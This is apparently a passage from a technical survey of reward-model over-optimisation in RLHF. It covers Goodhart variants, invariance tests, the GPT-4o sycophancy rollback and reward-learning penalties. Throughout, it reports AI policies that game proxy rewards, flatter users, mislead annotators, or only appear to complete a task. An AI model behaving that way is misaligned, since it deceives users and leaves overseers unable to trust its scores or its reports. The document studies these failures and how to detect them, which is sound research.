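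For those averages, Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. The gold scores for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning then followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. A larger $\alpha$ means that quality rises faster at first, and a larger $\beta$ means that it turns down sooner. The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold for the very first steps of training. The best-of-n formula passed a demanding check. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

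The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The peak's position and height are therefore

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the value of $d$ at which the score peaks. The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The table also assumes that the proxy score keeps rising at the gold curve's initial slope, although proxy scores in the experiment were only roughly linear in $d$.

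| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at 147 answers. It loses only 5% of its gain by 1,000 answers and a third by 60,000.

Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaks at a higher KL divergence. The policy's size had much less effect on the peak, which came at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But developers can't use one KL threshold as a general warning, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same change in quality. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend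 on their settings.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. So a developer who wants to train a separate reward model on each feedback source would probably need thousands of comparisons from each.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one in a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose almost in a straight line when plotted against $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, but $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. They also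 prove an upper limit on the gain in gold reward from any policy with KL divergence $K$:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit.

If $p$ is 1, adding 1,000 comparisons to a set of 100,000 raises the limit by less than 0.1%, so a developer loses very little by setting aside 1,000 comparisons for a test. But the theorem assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose which answers to compare. Labels on a trained policy's answers break this assumption and may be more useful.

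Newer training methods have not removed the problem. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared peak gold scores on prompts held out of training. The standard algorithms PPO and GRPO reached 1.20 and 1.27, and their own method, which allows for errors in the proxy, reached 1.43. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

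### New labels and reweighted old ones

The obvious remedy is to collect labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which developers call iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues predicted its effect from their curve. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

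At a fixed distance, the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. But the formula implies that a policy free to move further could reach a peak $k$ times as high after $k$ rounds as after one, and the peak can't keep growing at that rate for long.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. Each round added gold labels for 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence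 when each round restarted from the original policy.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage must come from having four times as much data, but the proxies improved considerably even when each round used only its own 1,000 prompts. Labels on recent answers therefore seem to help partly because of where the answers come from, and not only because they add data. Restarting the policy each round also helped, because policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had over-optimised badly. A late warning is therefore of little use to a developer who has not kept an earlier checkpoint.

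Ackermann and colleagues instead try to correct the reward model without new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy is likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two answers in a comparison, that comparison counts four times. With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's answers, as long as people's choices depend only on the text and the starting policy can write every answer that the current policy writes. Language models formally meet the second condition because they give every text some probability, but a finite data set may contain nothing like the new answers.

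On the summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, 71.4% after the reward model was retrained once and 73.6% after it was retrained twice. The method also did better than ordinary training with other policies and, by a smaller margin, on a chatbot task.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Because raw weights vary widely, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison a million times more likely under the current policy then gets a weight of 1.014. Ratios for whole summaries can be much more extreme, but the correction is still mild. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. In the same comparison,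 the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two.

In principle, a developer could use this method as a warning sign without collecting new labels. If reweighting the old comparisons greatly changed the reward model's scores, the original scores would depend heavily on which answers were in the data. But the weights here are so nearly equal that this check would have little power.

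### Policy checkpoints as environments

Iterated RLHF produces labelled answers from a series of policies, which is the data an invariance test needs. If the same annotators judge all the answers under the same instructions, the data from different policies differ only by covariate shift. Invariant risk minimisation has no advantage in that case, but the reward model can still fail an invariance test because its score keeps only part of what annotators see.

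The developer can compare preference rates at the same score gap, now with checkpoints as the sources. Suppose an answer can score one point higher either because it is better, in which case people prefer it 80% of the time, or only because it is longer, in which case they prefer it half the time. In the original data, 77% of one-point leads come from quality, so people prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. By a late checkpoint, only 30% of those leads come from quality, and people prefer the higher-scored answer 59% of the time. If the original data set is large, about 100 new comparisons at that gap will give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

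The developer can then look for the cause by matching pairs on a suspected feature. When the two responses in a pair are similar in length, every one-point lead comes from quality, and the rate is 80% at both checkpoints. The drop disappears, which suggests that length caused it.

The rate could fall at a late checkpoint even if the policy is still improving and has not found a shortcut. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. One likely reason is that good answers are harder to tell apart.

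A more serious difficulty is that late checkpoints may have almost no common support with the original data. Even at n = 1,000, which is only just past the peak in the table above, the best of the 1,000 answers usually ranks among the starting model's top 0.1%. The chance that both answers in a random pair rank that high is one in a million, so even Gao's 100,000 pairs would probably not include such a pair.

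The way optimisation works limits the test further. Best-of-n sampling and the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective both multiply each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the prompt and the score:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; h_x\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

Answers to the same prompt with equal scores therefore keep the same relative probabilities. If one answer scores 3 and another scores 2, the expected preference rate for that prompt doesn't depend on which policy wrote them or how badly that policy has over-optimised. The test can fail only because late checkpoints produce pairs such as 6 against 5 where the original data had 1 against 0. The test therefore measures whether a one-point gap corresponds to a weaker preference at the top of the scale than in the middle.

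A developer could start to find this out before training by sampling many answers from the starting model and asking people to compare the highest-scoring ones. But sampling 60,000 answers per prompt reaches a KL divergence of only 10, and Wolf and colleagues' policies went past 200. Reinforcement learning also only approximates the optimum, so the developer would still need labels on real checkpoints.

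Anyone paying for those labels could instead ask people whether the new answers are better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* calls the comparison of policy snapshots by crowdworkers a rigorous way to study robustness. This check works well once the damage is large, but it is very weak close to the peak. If the gold scores in the table are Bradley–Terry scores, people would prefer the answers from n = 147 to those from n = 60,000 about 58% of the time, and about 280 comparisons would be enough to detect this. They would prefer the answers from n = 147 to those from n = 1,000 only 51% of the time, which would take about 15,000 comparisons to detect.

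A developer can get a more sensitive test from the same labels by comparing them with the preference rate that the proxy score predicts. Between n = 147 and n = 1,000, the proxy score rises by 0.43, so people should prefer the newer answers 61% of the time. They prefer them 49% of the time, and about 140 comparisons can distinguish those rates. But the proxy score also fails this test too early. Between n = 10 and n = 147, people prefer the newer answers 54% of the time against a predicted 69%, although quality is still rising. The test detects inflation in the score, which happens well before over-optimisation begins. To estimate where quality peaks, a developer could fit Gao's curve to direct comparisons at a few early checkpoints.

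The invariance test can still help diagnose the problem. In one of the Anthropic runs described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, simply splitting the scores by type of prompt showed that the policy's scores had moved to the upper edge of the comparison data on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, but not on ordinary requests. Earlier policies had told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which is more useful than knowing only that the answers had become worse.

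However, correcting for an identified feature does not always reduce over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Forms of Goodhart's law

Whether there is a feature to name depends on why the score stopped tracking quality. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this happens into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

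Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting answers with high scores also selects answers with lucky errors. If true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$ are both normal with mean zero, Gao and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, half of every point gained is a real improvement in quality. This fraction is the same at all scores, so the preference rate at a given gap doesn't change between checkpoints, and the invariance test passes. That is the right result, because quality never falls in this model. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in their experiment mostly to something else.

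They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers outside the range where the score was accurate. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but stop improving beyond some length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate. An invariance test can detect it only with labels from the new range. In the example, length would not be a spurious feature in the original data, so no test on the original sources could expose the problem.

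The test is best suited to causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a policy that pads its answers breaks the link between length and quality, and labels on a checkpoint's answers can reveal the change. Gao and colleagues expect causal and regressional Goodhart to look much alike in their curves, so the shape of a curve would not distinguish the two.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. A policy that learned to mislead annotators would raise its score and also win their votes, so the preference rate at each gap would stay as predicted. An invariance test would miss this because it can't detect an error that the annotators share with the reward model. A policy can also mislead annotators without having any such goal. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic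 hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

There may also be no common feature. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with heavy-tailed error, where the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than exponentially as $t$ grows. Suppose this chance is $1/t^3$. Under the starting policy, one answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand gains more than a point of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. If the chance fell like $e^{-t}$ instead, raising it to one in a thousand would require a divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under heavy tails, for any target reward, some policy reaches it with almost no divergence and with quality no better than at the start. They don't show that training would find such a policy.

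An invariance test would probably miss this failure. In a sample of 780 comparisons, only one or two of the 1,560 answers would have the extreme error, and they would have nothing else in common if the errors are independent noise. Asking people which policy they prefer would not reveal the problem either, because the other 99.9% of answers are as good as before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true quality, and quality falls as the score rises among the highest scores.

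The available evidence suggests that reward models are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and the larger one's scores on text from a language model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, at a divergence of 13. They could not rule out heavy tails elsewhere, including in OpenAI's reward models.

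Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty eventually makes quality as high as one likes. In Gao's curves, quality eventually falls instead, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to a dependence between error and quality. That explanation is more promising for an invariance test, because a spurious feature would create such a dependence.

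Other kinds of dependence involve no spurious feature. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals quality except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it includes a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error has mean zero at every level of quality. A policy that keeps only answers scoring above 1 gets an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most of the remaining answers are middling ones with large errors. Labels on the high-scoring answers would show that higher scores no longer meant higher quality, but matching pairs on length, format or any other surface feature would not explain why.

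## The GPT-4o sycophancy update and changing human feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT's training combined several kinds of feedback, and the April update changed the mix. An invariance test would therefore have been run under very different conditions from those in the gold-reward experiments, where one fixed model supplied every label.

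### What changed and what the tests had shown

OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week it withdrew the update, and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

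OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good before the release. An A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, suggested that those users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred the new model's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

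The two accounts differ on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

In the A/B test, people said directly which model they preferred, and they favoured the faulty one. A test comparing two groups of people might have added some information.

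OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, it also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not mention comparing one source of feedback with another in either statement.

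### Established facts and suspected causes

OpenAI could know the dates, the new reward signal, the test results and the decision to release directly, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may each have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI has not published results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious experiment.

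According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the reporters add that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. OpenAI had also described thumbs ratings as an established part of its training, so it is unclear how much of the signal was new.

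Nor is it certain that this was over-optimisation in the strict sense, since OpenAI has not published reward scores alongside an independent measure of quality. A change in weights would be enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.5 and raises the thumbs reward by 1. If the thumbs reward has weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, flattery changes the total by

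$$-0.5\,(1-w) + w = 1.5\,w - 0.5,$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds one third. Training would then push towards flattery even if both reward models were exactly as accurate as before. A developer who tested each one separately could miss this, so any test has to examine the combined score.

### Paid raters and users as two environments

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or anyone else ran an invariance test on this update. A hypothetical test could treat paid raters as one environment and ChatGPT's users as the other.

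The test would need both groups' comparisons of pairs of answers, along with the combined reward score of each answer. Thumbs ratings alone would not be enough, because each one judges a single answer and some users rate more generously than others. OpenAI's A/B tests also collect side-by-side preferences, which are closer to what the test needs. The developer would then have to label which answers agree with the user and which push back, and make sure both groups had judged similar pairs.

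The informative comparisons pair an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief with one that corrects it. Suppose paid raters prefer the endorsing answer in 45% of these comparisons and users prefer it in 60%. A reward model fitted equally to both groups would predict 52.5%, too high for the raters and too low for the users. About 170 of these comparisons from each group would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. If only one comparison in ten is of this kind, the test would need about 1,700 comparisons from each group.

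Such a result would have been a reason to do further checks before adding the thumbs signal. The developer could have run the test before training a policy, because it needs only a reward model and some labelled answers. Older answers would work if enough of them agree with a mistaken user.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a reason to expect such a difference. A person who holds a false belief may prefer answers that share it. Users judge answers to their own questions, while paid raters usually judge answers to somebody else's, so users should reward agreement more. The paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it.

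### When the people change, the label changes

Modularity requires the same labelling process in every environment, but here the people are that process. Write $\Delta Q$ for the difference in quality between two answers and $\Delta F$ for the difference in flattery. A simple model of the choices in group $e$ is

$$P_e(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma\big(a_e\,\Delta Q + b_e\,\Delta F\big).$$

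If users like flattery more than paid raters do, $b_e$ differs between the groups and modularity fails, but the test would need that same difference to single out flattery. A failed test could therefore have given OpenAI a reason to look more closely, but OpenAI could not have used the theory to determine which group's judgements to trust or whether the reward model was at fault.

The groups might differ in expertise. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Among other things, it measured endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's account of events or moral judgement of other people. A majority of lay raters noticed endorsement in only 60% of the answers where two clinically trained raters had both found it. The lay raters also wrongly saw endorsement in 14% of the answers without it (a specificity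 of 86%).

Those figures are enough to produce a false alarm. Suppose trained raters always reject the endorsing answer in a pair, and lay raters have the same preference but choose at random when they don't notice a difference. If the lay raters' errors on the two answers are independent, they will reject the endorsing answer only 73% of the time. A few dozen comparisons would reveal this gap, even though the two groups have the same preference.

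Noise has a similar effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. If each person picks their usual favourite with a fixed probability, independently each time, that probability is about 80%. The same calculation gives about 85% for comparisons where people had first judged one answer "much better", and about 71% where they had judged it "slightly better". These samples are small, but they suggest that two groups with identical tastes could give quite different judgements if one had closer pairs to compare or was in more of a hurry.

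A developer can partly allow for noise by using the ratio $b_e/a_e$, because random choices pull every preference rate towards 50% and so shrink $a_e$ and $b_e$ by roughly the same factor. Random choices also can't turn a preference for correction into a preference for agreement, so a reversal such as 45% against 60% is better evidence than a mere difference. Detecting a reversal requires more data, however, because it takes about 780 pairs to show that the raters' 45% is really below 50%.

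Differences in expertise are harder to rule out. If answers that endorse the user's view also tend to be warmer, lay raters may prefer them for their warmth and not notice the endorsement. That could reverse the preference even if people don't differ in how much they like being told they are right. Some of the difference may also be real disagreement, since a user who wants comfort after a bad day and a paid rater checking an answer against written instructions can both be right about what they want. The test would show the same broken invariance in all these cases.

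### A preference that everyone shares

The opposite problem is worse because it triggers no alarm. If every group likes flattery equally, flattery is a direct and stable cause of the label, and an invariance method that keeps it is working correctly. Such methods are designed to identify what causes people's choices, and they don't measure whether those choices are good.

There is fairly strong evidence that this preference is widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a personal conflict where online opinion had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model. Participants rated the sycophantic replies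 9% to 15% higher in quality. Some traits affected the ratings, but none of those tested significantly changed the effect of sycophancy. Splitting raters by age or by attitude to AI might therefore not have produced environments that differed in how much raters favoured sycophancy. However, all the participants lived in the United States, so raters elsewhere may differ more.

The experiments also bear on the two groups in the thought experiment. On a seven-point scale, sycophancy raised the quality rating by 0.64 and 0.90 points for people who imagined the conflict, and by 0.46 for people who discussed their own. We would expect the opposite if people were more partial to agreement when judging answers to their own questions. The comparison is not a clean test of the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, because the formats differed and the people imagining a conflict had to rate the reply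 from the user's point of view. But the result makes it less likely that paid raters would have been a reliable control for ChatGPT's users.

If both groups preferred the flattering answer 60% of the time, a reward model would learn to score it $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41, higher than an equally good rival. Both groups would show the same 60% preference rate at that gap, so the reward model would pass the test. With a KL penalty of 0.04, the exact optimum of RLHF would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by about 25,000. A mild shared preference can therefore dominate a policy even when the feedback sources agree.

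More labels don't help. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and show when agreement still increases. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they take pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer and compute

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right].$$

If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, $B$ is the average score advantage that the reward model gives to agreement. When $B$ is positive, even light optimisation makes the policy agree more. The average win rate is not a safe substitute for $B$. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, its average win rate is 54%, but $B$ is negative because the score gap against agreement in the tenth pair is larger than the other nine gaps combined.

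Measuring the same advantage directly in a finished reward model requires no second group of raters. Shapira and colleagues found that the advantage was positive on 30% to 40% of prompts for public reward models. Measuring it would have been a better check on the GPT-4o update than an invariance test, but someone has to suspect that agreement is the problem and know which of the users' beliefs are false. OpenAI already suspected this, having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

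Formatting poses the same problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined votes on a French website where people compare two anonymous models, and found bold text and varied vocabulary to be the most stable correlates of winning. Both could well pass an invariance test. Whether they should depends on something votes can't show, which is whether bold text makes answers easier to use or only makes them look better.

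### Assigning answers at random and recording who judged them

Better data collection can solve some of these problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats each comparison as a small medical trial, in which the prompt and two answers are the treatment and the person's choice is the outcome. Two conditions matter most for using the recorded choices to infer what other people would have chosen. The first, unconfoundedness, is that what people see must not depend on what they would prefer. The second, positivity, is that every combination of relevant features must have some chance of appearing in the data.

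Product feedback easily breaks the first condition because the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and happen to like such answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon highly in general. Similarly, people who use ChatGPT for emotional support may both see more flattering answers and like them more.

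Their first experiment tests what happens when positivity nearly fails. They used UltraFeedback, a data set that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, and created labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They then varied the correlation $\rho$ between the two features in 15,000 training comparisons. The second column of the table comes from their formula for normally distributed features, $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The last column gives accuracy on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

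| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the features conflict | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that column would see little wrong. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, which puts ordinary preference data near the third row. Conflicting pairs are harder even without a correlation, but that explains only part of the gap.

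The second experiment adds confounding by the rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has judgements of helpfulness for one set of prompts and judgements of harmlessness for another. A later project had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. This let them vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, from 50% (random assignment) to 100% (the original data). They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples labelled with the rater's aim. The simple model took the aim as an extra input. The two-headed model learned one set of features and scored them separately for each aim. The adversarial model was also trained to discard any feature that revealed the rater's aim. The table gives accuracy on the mismatched combinations, where guessing would score 50%.

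| Aim matches prompt type in training | Simple | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models did little better than guessing, and the more elaborate designs didn't help. With 10% mismatched examples, the adversarial model gained more than five points. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit by randomising a small part of the data. On matched combinations, random assignment lowered the simple model's accuracy from 64.1% to 60.9%, so an ordinary held-out test would have favoured the confounded data. The experiment was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the models were given each rater's aim, while OpenAI can't see why a user pressed thumbs-up.

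For a product like ChatGPT, random assignment would mean sending some consenting users' prompts, with the model's answers, to paid raters, and showing some users the answers to a stranger's prompt. Comparing users with paid raters on the same pairs of answers would show how the two groups differ. Comparing how users judge answers to their own prompts and to other people's would test the conjecture about authorship. Repeating a few comparisons with the same person would measure noise, and including some trained raters would help identify differences due to expertise.

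Random assignment doesn't restore modularity, because the two groups still contain different people. Recorded traits can help with that. If $C$ stands for what the developer knows about the rater, such as expertise, aim and whether they wrote the prompt, the hypothesis becomes

$$Y \perp E \mid D,\, C,$$

where $D$ is the score gap. The test then compares similar people across sources. It works only if $C$ includes whatever makes the groups differ, and each added trait leaves fewer comparisons in each cell. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters for short reasons, which could reveal aims that no demographic record contains. They note that data from several environments might allow weaker assumptions, but leave that case for future work.

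None of this helps with a preference that everyone shares. Random assignment would only measure more precisely how much people like flattery. A developer would need a different kind of label. OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction is a step towards one, but measuring satisfaction by return visits would probably preserve the bias. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had done well on daily return. People's behaviour after the conversation may be more informative. When participants in the same experiments wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

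## Training reward functions with an invariance penalty

Several research teams have built invariance into training by penalising a reward function or policy that behaves differently across groups of data. Each method computes a quantity that a developer could in principle monitor as a warning sign, but none of the teams checked whether that quantity changes before true quality falls.

### Demonstrators as environments

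The most direct use of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task rather than from choices between answers. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann treat each demonstrator as an environment in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024). They assume that all the demonstrators pursue the same goal nearly optimally but have different habits. A reward function fitted to the pooled demonstrations may then reward the most popular route for its own sake.

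Their model gives a trajectory $\xi$, a sequence of states and actions, a probability proportional to $e^{\psi^\top\varphi(\xi)}$, where $\varphi$ contains features learned by a neural network and $\psi$ contains their weights. The IRMv1 penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $\psi$, and here it has a simple form:

$$D_e = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator } e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi(\xi)]\,\Big\|^2.$$

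The penalty for each demonstrator is the squared distance between the average features of that demonstrator's trajectories and the average that the model predicts. Suppose one demonstrator always takes the upper route to a goal and another always takes the lower one. A feature that records the upper route averages 1 for the first demonstrator and 0 for the second. The total penalty is lowest when the model predicts the upper route half the time, which still gives a penalty of 0.25 for each demonstrator. A feature that records reaching the goal averages 1 for both, so the penalty is zero if the model predicts that the goal is always reached. The network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the route feature while keeping the goal feature.

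The main experiment used five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations for each. The demonstrations came from trained policies, and the researchers added random noise to the actions about 30% of the time to make the demonstrations more diverse. After learning a reward function, they changed the robot's body mass, joint range, motor range or friction and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table gives the new policy's true return after a change in body mass, for one of the three learning algorithms tested. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that limits how sharply the learned function can change and does not depend on who gave each demonstration.

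| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all three algorithms, the invariance penalty beat no penalty in all 15 cases and the smoothness penalty in 14. But the smoothness penalty achieved most of the gain for three of the robots in the table, so much of the benefit may come from restraining the network in any way. The differences between the two penalties were also often smaller than the spread between runs. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty separately for each robot, based on how well the resulting policies performed, which a developer without the true reward can't do.

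The penalty made no significant difference to policies during the original training and helped only once the robots had changed. Testing under the original conditions would therefore not have revealed the faulty reward functions. Ovinnikov and colleagues don't compare the size of the penalty with the true return, so they don't show whether a high penalty would have revealed them. A low penalty would be weak evidence that a reward function is sound, because Yoshida and Slavakis prove that a close fit to the training data makes the penalty small. It is also unclear whether these failures are over-optimisation, since a walker with a return of −3 may never have learned to walk.

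### Equal scores across inferred groups

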